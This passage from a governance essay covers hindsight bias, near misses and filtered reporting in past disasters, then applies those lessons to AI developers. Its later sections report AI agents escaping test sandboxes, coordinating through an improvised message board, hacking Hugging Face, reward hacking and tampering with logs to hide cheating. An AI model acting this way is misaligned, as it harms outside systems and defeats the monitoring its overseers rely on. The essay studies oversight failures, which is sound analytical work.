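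Guilbault and colleagues also found a smaller effect for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so the average may overstate the bias for disasters. However, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies did.

### From probability to blame

A modest shift in the estimated probability of harm can change a verdict that depends on a threshold. Under a formula from Judge Learned Hand that American courts often use, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The court is supposed to use the probability as it looked before the accident.

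Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. A winter bridge operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. Some students heard the evidence as presented at a planning meeting, before any flood. The rest heard it as presented at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

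At the planning meeting, 24 percent of the students (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 57 percent (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned roughly half of the trial group about hindsight bias and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

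It is less clear which group was right. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent, and had never risen as high as the new bridge, which seems to favor the planners. But ice or a loose boat could also dam the river under the bridge, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized. The experiment shows that people judge the same evidence differently before and after a flood, but it does not show that hindsight accounts for all of the error.

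The students also decided alone, without deliberating as a real jury would. But professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes a study in which judges who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence, than judges who didn't know it.

Outcome bias can affect a verdict even when everyone agrees on the odds. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey with 692 people instead of the original 20. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Either he or his doctor chose the operation.

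On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. The decision was good in both cases, because the operation offered an average of 13.8 more years (0.92 × 15) against 10 without it, even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors. When the operation failed, participants judged the doctor more harshly than the patient. Executives are in the doctor's position, since they mostly take risks on other people's behalf.

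Most participants also thought that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said that it shouldn't, and even they rated the failed operation lower. Many members of an inquiry may therefore disagree with an instruction to set the outcome aside.

### How courts read the same warning

Delaware's bad-faith standard protects directors from some hindsight bias because the court has to decide what they actually knew, and it can at least look at the documents. To decide what a careful director would have foreseen, the court would have to estimate in hindsight how likely the disaster was, which people do badly.

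Documents still need interpreting, and shareholders and judges disagreed about how much a director should infer from the same GM slide on customer deaths and the same Boeing reports on incorrect sign-offs. A reader who knows about the deaths or the missing bolts will more easily draw the more serious inference.

The Boeing suit that went forward followed 346 deaths, while the suit that Zurn dismissed followed an accident in which nobody died. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to tell whether the number of deaths affected the outcomes.

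Courts have no consistent method for deciding when an outcome is relevant to judging a decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes a "scattershot" approach in which courts sometimes accept the outcome as evidence of the decision's quality and sometimes exclude it.

### Near misses that look like successes

Knowing the outcome can also make people too lenient. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but didn't, by luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed. If luck made the difference between the near miss and the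 failure, those two managers deserved similar ratings.

In a second set of experiments, participants had to choose between safer and riskier options. In one experiment, two groups saw the same information about failures, but one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Their choices may therefore not have come from learning that the system was tougher than it looked.

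This fits the history of the O-rings and the foam. It also adds to Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance, because the experiments produced a similar effect in individuals with no shared history or launch schedule.

People do not always read a near miss this way. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The same researchers call these "resilient" near misses, as opposed to "vulnerable" ones, according to *Interpreting Near Misses* by AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists. The wording of a report may therefore matter. "The backup ring held" and "only the backup ring held" describe the same flight, but the second is more likely to worry a manager.

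Also, if managers record near misses as successes, investigators will later find fewer past warnings than there were. The Texas City tower, for example, had overfilled in most of its startups, and no one had reported it.

### The false-alarm problem

True precursors of disaster are rare, so even managers who filter concerns very well will pass on mostly false alarms. Suppose employees raise 1,000 concerns a year, one of which is a true precursor, and managers pass on 90 percent of true precursors and 5 percent of everything else. Executives and the board then receive about 51 concerns a year (0.9 + 0.05 × 999), of which under 2 percent are true precursors.

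These managers are doing their job well, since they have removed 95 percent of the noise and would rarely filter out the concern that matters. But an executive who dismissed all 51 concerns without reading them would be right about 98 percent of them. If the disaster then happens, investigators will single out one concern and ask why nobody acted on it.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in her 1962 study of Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. American officials had relevant signals mixed with a great many irrelevant ones. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

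Reducing false alarms improves the pile much more than catching the last few real ones:

| True precursors passed on | False alarms passed on | Concerns reaching the top | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 percent | 51 | 1.8 percent |
| 99 percent | 5 percent | 51 | 1.9 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 11 | 8 percent |

Few concerns are real warnings, but that does not justify ignoring them. Suppose a true precursor has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $1 billion disaster. Each of the 51 concerns then carries an expected loss of about $1.8 million (0.018 × 0.1 × $1 billion). Checking each one for $50,000, or about $2.6 million in total, would clearly be worthwhile, but shutting down for each one at a cost of $10 million would not.

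False alarms are therefore a good reason not to stop work for every concern, but they do little to justify leaving concerns uninvestigated. Linda Ham's decision not to get pictures of Columbia's wing looks worse than NASA's general reluctance to ground the shuttle over foam, because pictures would have interrupted some experiments, while grounding the fleet would have stopped the whole program.

Managers may also fear that false alarms will teach people to ignore warnings, but there is some evidence against this. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 and struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, the researchers found no "cry wolf" effect on evacuation. This finding may not apply to the executive in the example, who gets 50 false alarms a year, because the residents had experienced only one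 recently.

Wohlstetter concluded that no method will provide certainty, so plans have to work without it. This is an argument for engineering designs that stay safe even if everyone misreads the warnings. For example, connecting the Texas City drum to a flare would have reduced the danger whether or not anyone in London understood the audits.

### Warnings that no disaster followed

Studies of ignored warnings almost always begin with a disaster and work backwards. They can show that people gave warnings beforehand, but not how often people give similar warnings and no disaster follows.

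Suppose that 90 percent of plants that had a disaster had a serious written warning on file, but so did 60 percent of plants that had no disaster. If one plant in 100 has a disaster, finding such a warning raises the probability of a disaster only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. Someone who studied only the disasters would see the 90 percent and conclude that these warnings were highly informative.

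On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers made a similar mistake by looking only at flights with damaged O-rings. Including the undamaged flights would have strengthened the argument against launching, but it could just as easily have weakened it, so the comparison is worth making before anyone knows the answer.

The same gap affects some of the most striking evidence about Texas City. Shortly before the explosion, the refinery's safety manager wrote in an email that something bigger was about to happen there. We can't tell how much weight that email deserved without knowing how many safety managers at other refineries were writing the same thing, and nobody seems to have counted.

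Choosing cases because they ended in disaster also leaves out the warnings that worked. When an engineer reports a cracked part and the company replaces it, usually nobody holds an inquiry or writes a book about it. Readers can therefore learn from the famous cases how reporting fails, but not how often.

### Questions that do not need the outcome

A fairer way to judge a warning is to ask questions that someone could have answered on the day it arrived. Was it written down, and did it name a particular part or procedure? Did an existing rule require someone to escalate it? How many similar warnings were there? The false-alarm calculation suggests also asking how much time and money it would have taken to look further.

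The table applies these questions to the first time Lawrence Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint in 1985 and to the 2023 report to Boeing's directors about incorrect sign-offs.

| Question | O-ring waiver | Report on sign-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Was it specific? | Yes. Thiokol had measured the damage to a ring in one nozzle joint | Partly. It described false or mistaken stamps, but apparently not the removal instruction |
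| Did a rule require escalation? | Yes. Marshall had to report launch constraints to Level II | It had already reached the directors |
| How many were like it? | The shuttle had 748 items with the same rating, but this one had a constraint on flying | Dozens of other problems appeared in the board's reports |
| What would it have cost to look further? | Very little to tell Arnold Aldrich, though a redesign would take over two years | One question about which procedures confused workers |

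The O-ring waiver comes out worse, because Marshall would have broken a reporting rule even if Challenger had landed safely.

Boeing's directors broke no obvious rule. In 2023, the best reason to single out the sign-offs was that managers had tried to fix them and reported no meaningful improvement.

These questions reduce the role of hindsight but do not remove it, because someone still has to choose which warning to examine. Nobody would be discussing this waiver if the shuttle had not exploded. A company could avoid this problem by giving reviewers 50 old warnings, including a few that preceded accidents, with the outcomes removed, and asking which ones they would escalate. If the reviewers also passed over the warning that the original manager missed, the manager's mistake was probably understandable.

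Courts would find it harder to hide the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that the jurors who decide on negligence do not know what happened, but jurors would usually guess that an accident had led to the trial. A more practical option is to make reviewers write down reasons events could have gone differently. The studies that reduced the bias required people to write down such reasons, whereas the judge in the drawbridge experiment only asked participants to think about them.

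### Hindsight bias as an excuse

Executives can also misuse the idea of hindsight bias. Any criticism of a past decision comes after it, so a company that wants to avoid blame can dismiss any criticism as hindsight. In the comments on the LessWrong essay *Hindsight bias*, a reader discussing intelligence failures complained of a "bias-correction bias", in which people assume that a bias explains a criticism just because it could. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that following up every warning that looked equally severe at the time would have been prohibitively expensive.

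Both have a point, and numbers would help settle a given case. Yudkowsky's reply works if there were many equally serious warnings and each took a lot of effort to check, so a company that uses this defense should be able to produce the other warnings. GM's lawyers could probably do this for the years before 2010, but hardly for 2013.

Outcomes are also evidence about risk. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a plant is dangerous, meaning it has an accident every 20 years on average, and a 90 percent chance that it is safe, with one every 1,000 years. If the plant has an accident this year, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 85 percent. The regulator should not ignore this, but the accident alone cannot show that the managers knew about the danger.

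Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to punish people for errors in a fallible system without also improving the system. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on his paper, warns that people who find the past unsurprising may face a "surprise-full future". An organization that decides an accident was easy to foresee may replace the manager who missed it and leave the reporting system unchanged. But concluding that nobody could have foreseen the accident would also give it a reason to change nothing.

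Hindsight bias shifts judgments by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, which limits how much it can excuse. A shift of that size can make a close decision look like a blunder, as in the drawbridge experiment, but it cannot explain criticism that people made before the outcome. Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch the night before it, and Columbia's engineers asked for pictures while the crew was still in orbit. Hindsight may lead us to overrate how persuasive these engineers were, but they saw beforehand that something might be wrong.

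## How far the lessons carry over to AI developers

In July 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the attack.

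Applying the older cases to AI developers rests on four premises:

- Evidence of danger first appears low in the company.
- Pressure to release products is strong.
- Directors depend on managers for most of what they know.
- The hazard is central to the business.

The evidence from OpenAI supports all four fairly well. Much less is public about Anthropic, and less again about other developers.

### A warning's path through OpenAI

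OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability by having agents attack practice targets in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. It switches off some safeguards for these tests to see what the models can do without them.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the problem to training runs that spring. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal server for software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

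| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced an alert about network scanning to a hacking test and the message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, which had crashed | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
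| July 19–20 | Responders followed up a new alert and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, four days before OpenAI suspected its own agents.

The June 27 decision looks bad now, but the on-call staff had an innocent explanation for the suspicious activity. It came from a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to hack things. NASA's managers had similarly treated the foam strike on Columbia as within past experience. One OpenAI employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's 2025 restructuring.

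What happened to the information afterwards is harder to excuse. OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". On-call staff had known about the board for eight days by then. The rebuild happened to erase the board, but nobody had told those leaders to look for another, and agents set one up on July 8.

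The first premise therefore holds, and this is one of the most precisely dated examples of filtered reporting in any industry. However, it comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company had reasons to describe what happened as a coordination failure.

The public record contains almost nothing about reporting above that level. OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executives once they had worked out how far the attack had spread. On July 24 it said that its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, was overseeing the review (Fortune, 2026). That appears to be the earliest public sign that any director knew. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Anthropic does not seem to have published when its directors learned of its own agents' escapes.

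Government investigators may eventually establish the dates. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*). Fifty-one House Democrats had already written to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

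### What the executives had heard

OpenAI's top executives had received a different warning months before the attack, when two employees emailed them to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. *The New York Times* saw the messages, and *The Straits Times* carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the two employees said that no new security measures followed.

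This warning seems quite sound even without hindsight. The employees named a specific weakness, and a check would have shown whether they were right. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its automated monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, did not run on the tests in question. When the company later ran one of its review systems on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

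The evidence on how common such warnings were is mixed. Current employees described the exchange as typical, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report. If so, security concerns were common at OpenAI. That helps explain why executives passed over one of them, but it makes their failure to deal with the cause harder to understand. A spokesman replied that the company takes every concern seriously, has channels for raising them, and has slowed some of its development.

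The executives therefore had a general warning but not the most alarming evidence for it, which a team lower down had. Nothing public suggests that the emails mentioned the message board. An executive who had heard both the warning and the evidence would have had a much better reason to delay the tests.

OpenAI sometimes delayed models despite pressure to release them. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally asked it to delay a model. He said the committee had met no pushback, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its work and held back its next model, Astra. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused training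 again in September because agents had escaped the improved sandbox. That escape became public within about a week.

But most of these pauses came after the attack had made headlines, when continuing would also have been damaging. In November 2026, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic were still accusing management of putting competition ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarizes an Axios report. Researchers who worry about safety are more likely to talk to reporters than those who don't, so this is weak evidence of how common the view is. The exchange of emails is stronger evidence for the second premise.

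### What OpenAI's directors can find out

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was reinstated within five days.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, answered that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the reason for it.

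These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them about safety without knowing of any particular unsafe product. A board is in roughly that position when it suspects that information is being filtered but cannot find out what is being left out.

In a 2025 deposition in the Musk case, Ilya Sutskever, who was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The independent directors thus depended for some of their information on two insiders willing to go around the chief executive, and they had little means of checking it.

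OpenAI's directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive and, unlike Theranos's board in 2008, they used it, but they could not make the decision last. A board that wants to act on a warning may also have to persuade employees and investors who have not seen the evidence.

OpenAI has since restructured, and a nonprofit foundation now controls a company with outside shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, belongs to the nonprofit's board. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its board receives about safety decisions. This access would not inform him of an incident that managers had not reported to the company's board.

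Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. The group has opposed OpenAI's plans and was working from public documents, so the committee may have unannounced help. If it doesn't, Kolter's expertise is a smaller advantage than it looks, because he can understand a technical report better than BP's directors could but still depends on someone deciding to send him one.

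### Is the hazard central to the business?

Safety is at least as central to a company whose main product is advanced AI as it was to Blue Bell.

Unlike listeria in ice cream or a faulty sensor on an airplane, a dangerous capability in an AI model can also be valuable. The agents used their ability to find flaws in software and persist through obstacles against Hugging Face. That ability is also useful to an AI developer's customers, so the developer cannot simply remove it.

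Training made this worse at OpenAI. Sabin describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward for succeeding. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so the company had unintentionally encouraged agents to break rules. A refinery would be in a comparable position if it paid bonuses for overfilling the tower.

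### Anthropic and the speed of its research

Anthropic's main case concerns its judgment of how much AI speeds up AI research, which it estimates in periodic risk reports. Developers and outside experts worry that this speed-up could become so large that safety work falls behind.

In May, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its first review of what the company wrote about automated research in its February 2026 report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. It also cited earlier work showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey involved.

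In August Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, was now writing a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR, with access to internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a review of the August report, it said Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

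Anthropic and METR meant different things by "twice as fast". Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR compared how fast models improved in two periods. METR's estimate was also for October, while Anthropic's August report covered February to July. The figures alone therefore would not prove that Anthropic had been wrong in August, and the criticism rests on METR's reading of the internal evidence. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence because Anthropic withheld the most informative parts, saying they could help other developers move faster.

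No public source shows what estimate Anthropic's directors had. They may have seen the same figures as everyone else, or better ones. But an outside reviewer pointed to a gap in the company's reasoning in the spring and was still pressing the point in the fall. Boeing's directors had no such reviewer for MCAS.

The August report also disclosed a failure that no employee could have escalated, because nobody knew about it. One of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anybody noticed, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Better reporting lines don't help with such a problem until someone looks for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself, though this assumes that it was not leaving out worse ones.

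### Where AI developers differ

#### Measuring the danger

BP could have judged its refineries by counting leaks, but AI developers have no agreed measure of danger. They rely on tests of what a model can do, which become less informative as models improve. By August, models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The company described its overall risks in words such as "low" and "very low", which directors cannot easily compare from one report to the next.

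A developer can still record some useful figures, such as how often agents reach the internet without permission or what share of its tests run without monitoring. Neither figure measures the danger of a catastrophe, but both would have indicated problems at OpenAI in June 2026.

#### Few accidents, many near misses

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of the 737 MAX crashes, so developers have little direct experience of how one would start, but they have had near misses. According to 杨, OpenAI had recorded more than ten worrying incidents by late September. In some, its systems tried to break into organizations without being instructed to, and in others they hid mistakes or made up data. Google and Meta have also disclosed escapes.

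A refinery with many near misses would have a good picture of its weaknesses. Lessons from near misses go out of date sooner at an AI developer, because each new model may behave differently from the one before. Five years without an incident is only weak evidence that a refinery is safe, and five months without one on an AI model is even weaker evidence that its successor is safe.

#### Who investigates

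The NTSB can demand records after a plane accident and chooses its own questions, but nobody has that role for AI. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, to study the agents' behavior. They worked at the company for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). By comparison, the CSB interviewed 370 people when it investigated the Texas City explosion.

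OpenAI also limited the dates under review. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues themselves give the period as June 26 to July 13, which is probably more reliable. In either case, they did not cover the team that saw the message board in May or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The researchers wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about the agents' behavior, but the researchers did not study who inside the company knew what.

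In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal called for mandatory independent audits after reports that OpenAI had restricted this audit. He was promoting his own bill, but the restriction on dates supports his argument. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of root causes, which it expects would require deep access and could take weeks or months.

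#### Founders who understand the technology

BP's directors knew little about refining, and few of Boeing's were aviation engineers. The leaders of AI companies often have technical backgrounds, and several have written at length about the dangers of what they build. As a result, less detail should be lost between engineers and executives. These leaders would also find it much harder to say that nobody could have predicted an accident.

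But expertise did not protect OpenAI in 2026. Employees told the *Times* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Lawrence Mulloy also understood the O-rings better than almost anyone above him, and his confidence was part of the problem. A leader who has thought about catastrophic AI for years may even be less alarmed than they should be by a dull report about a software server.

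#### Speed

Astra was still awaiting release in late August 2026, and by the end of September OpenAI had already put the release of a successor, GPT-6.1, on hold. If a company releases a new version every five weeks and its board meets every 13 weeks, two or three versions will come out between meetings, and the directors will mostly review models that customers already use.

Incidents move even faster. The agents' attack on Hugging Face ended five days after they returned to the internet on July 8. A regular quarterly meeting has about a 5 percent chance (5 ÷ 91) of falling within any given five-day period. The early signs were visible for much longer, about 55 days between May 26 and July 20, and the chance of a meeting in a period that long is about 60 percent. Directors could therefore have learned of the problem in time from a routine report, but only if staff had included it despite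 thinking it was minor.

#### Secrecy

AI developers restrict information for commercial and security reasons, which can leave decision-makers as poorly informed as Columbia's managers were about the military's cameras. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. Fewer people know about such a model, which lowers the risk of theft but also means that fewer people might notice a problem or hear a colleague's doubts.

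An AI developer can share secrets more easily with its directors than with the public. Sharing them with independent reviewers is harder than sharing them with directors, because the most useful evidence may be exactly what a competitor would want.

#### Evidence that AI helps to write

Evidence that an AI model is dangerous can come from the model itself, and the model may try to alter it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and logs to hide that they had cheated on a test. Thiokol did not face this problem, because an O-ring could not alter the company's records.

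The models' written reasoning at least described these attempts very explicitly, so a monitor that reads it can catch them. That protection may weaken. Blumenthal wrote that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to audit, and Not For Private Gain repeated a rumor that a technique used to make the model smarter also made its reasoning harder to monitor.

People also cannot read all the evidence. OpenAI's investigation covered millions of records of models at work. Reading one million of them at five minutes each would take one person about 42 years of full-time work, so companies have to use software for most of the reading and summarizing.

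An AI reviewer may well be more thorough than a tired manager, and it has no career to protect. But it may repeat the same mistake. Suppose it misses 10 percent of violations at random. If one type of violation occurs five times, the chance of missing all five is 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5). But if it can't recognize that type, it will miss all five, and running it again won't help. As with hotlines, a second reviewer is useful only if it catches violations that the first one misses.

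### The new reporting duties

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is unusual in requiring AI companies to show their directors specific safety information. Large developers of the most advanced models must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses. The law also forbids retaliation.

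These requirements address several failures in the older cases. The company has to share employees' reports with its directors, so managers cannot decide that a report is too minor for the board. Directors will also find it harder to claim later that nobody told them, which makes a serious report a potential red flag under Delaware law. Employees who think that speaking up is pointless at least learn what happened to their reports.

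The duty covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies only when they believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

This process probably would not have brought the May sighting to OpenAI's directors. The team that saw agents using the message board did not understand its significance, so its members had no reason to report it. Even if one of them had reported it on May 26, a quarterly summary might not have reached the directors until August. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring would have been more likely to use the process, because they already thought the matter was serious.

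The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, they should define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level, from operational teams to the board. They should also separate the people who own a risk from those who oversee it and those who check that the controls work, and give each group adequate resources.

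Such a division would have helped General Motors' committees. It is less useful against filtered reporting, because the code can establish that a named director oversees a risk without ensuring that a particular piece of bad news reaches that director.

Legal duties can also encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's older safety policy. The older policy covers models used only inside the company, while the new framework largely covers models that outsiders can use. If that reading is right, the promises backed by legal penalties are weakest for the kind of model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

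Employees also have to believe that the protection is real. In October 2026 OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had helped investigate the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three of them published a letter answering allegations about why they were fired, and that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight.

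The dismissals may have had nothing to do with what the three had found. But even a false rumor that they were connected could keep colleagues quiet, as Morrison and Milliken warned.

Shareholders could in principle sue the directors of either company as well. Marcus thinks OpenAI's board should be liable if it does nothing about the company's management. A suit over the period before July 2026 would be difficult under Delaware's bad-faith standard, because OpenAI had a safety committee that had delayed models, and the known warnings went no higher than executives. Since July the directors have had an unmistakable warning, as Boeing's directors did after the Lion Air crash, and another after the September escape. Their legal position now depends mostly on how they responded, and the pauses would count in their favor.

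### Which mechanisms transfer

Rules that require certain types of event to be escalated seem to carry over best. OpenAI plans to use such rules for behavior such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. The May sighting would have met both descriptions, so nobody would have needed to recognize how serious it was to escalate it. The company also plans to specify who can stop a test. But the four parts of its new protocol do not include a rule for when to tell the directors. NASA's experience with the launch constraint also shows that people don't always follow even a clear rule.

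Some other mechanisms need changes, such as aviation's confidential reporting system, which depends on people noticing something and choosing to report it. AI developers have detailed logs of what agents do, so they can find many near misses without waiting for someone to report them. They would still need a trusted outside body to compare incidents across companies without revealing secrets.

| Mechanism | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
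|---|---|---|
| Automatic escalation of certain events | Yes | Staff can see that an agent reached the internet without agreeing on how dangerous it is |
| A named person who can stop the work | Yes | On-call staff need clear authority, because an attack can take days |
| A board safety committee with its own staff | Yes | Part-time directors otherwise depend on managers' choices |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | In altered form | They need a recipient who may lawfully see company secrets |
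| Regular safety reports to directors | In altered form | Quarterly reports need urgent alerts between them |
| Leading indicators | In altered form | Companies should count escapes and unmonitored tests, since capability tests wear out |
| Shared reporting of near misses | In altered form | Logs can supply the incidents, and an outside body has to protect the secrets |
| Independent engineers who can halt a program | In altered form | They need to run their own tests and read the original logs, not only AI summaries |
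| Independent accident investigation | In altered form | Investigators need legal powers and access to models, which nobody has given them |
| A long record without accidents as evidence of safety | No | The next model may behave differently |
| One-time approval of a fixed design | No | Developers change their models every few weeks or months |
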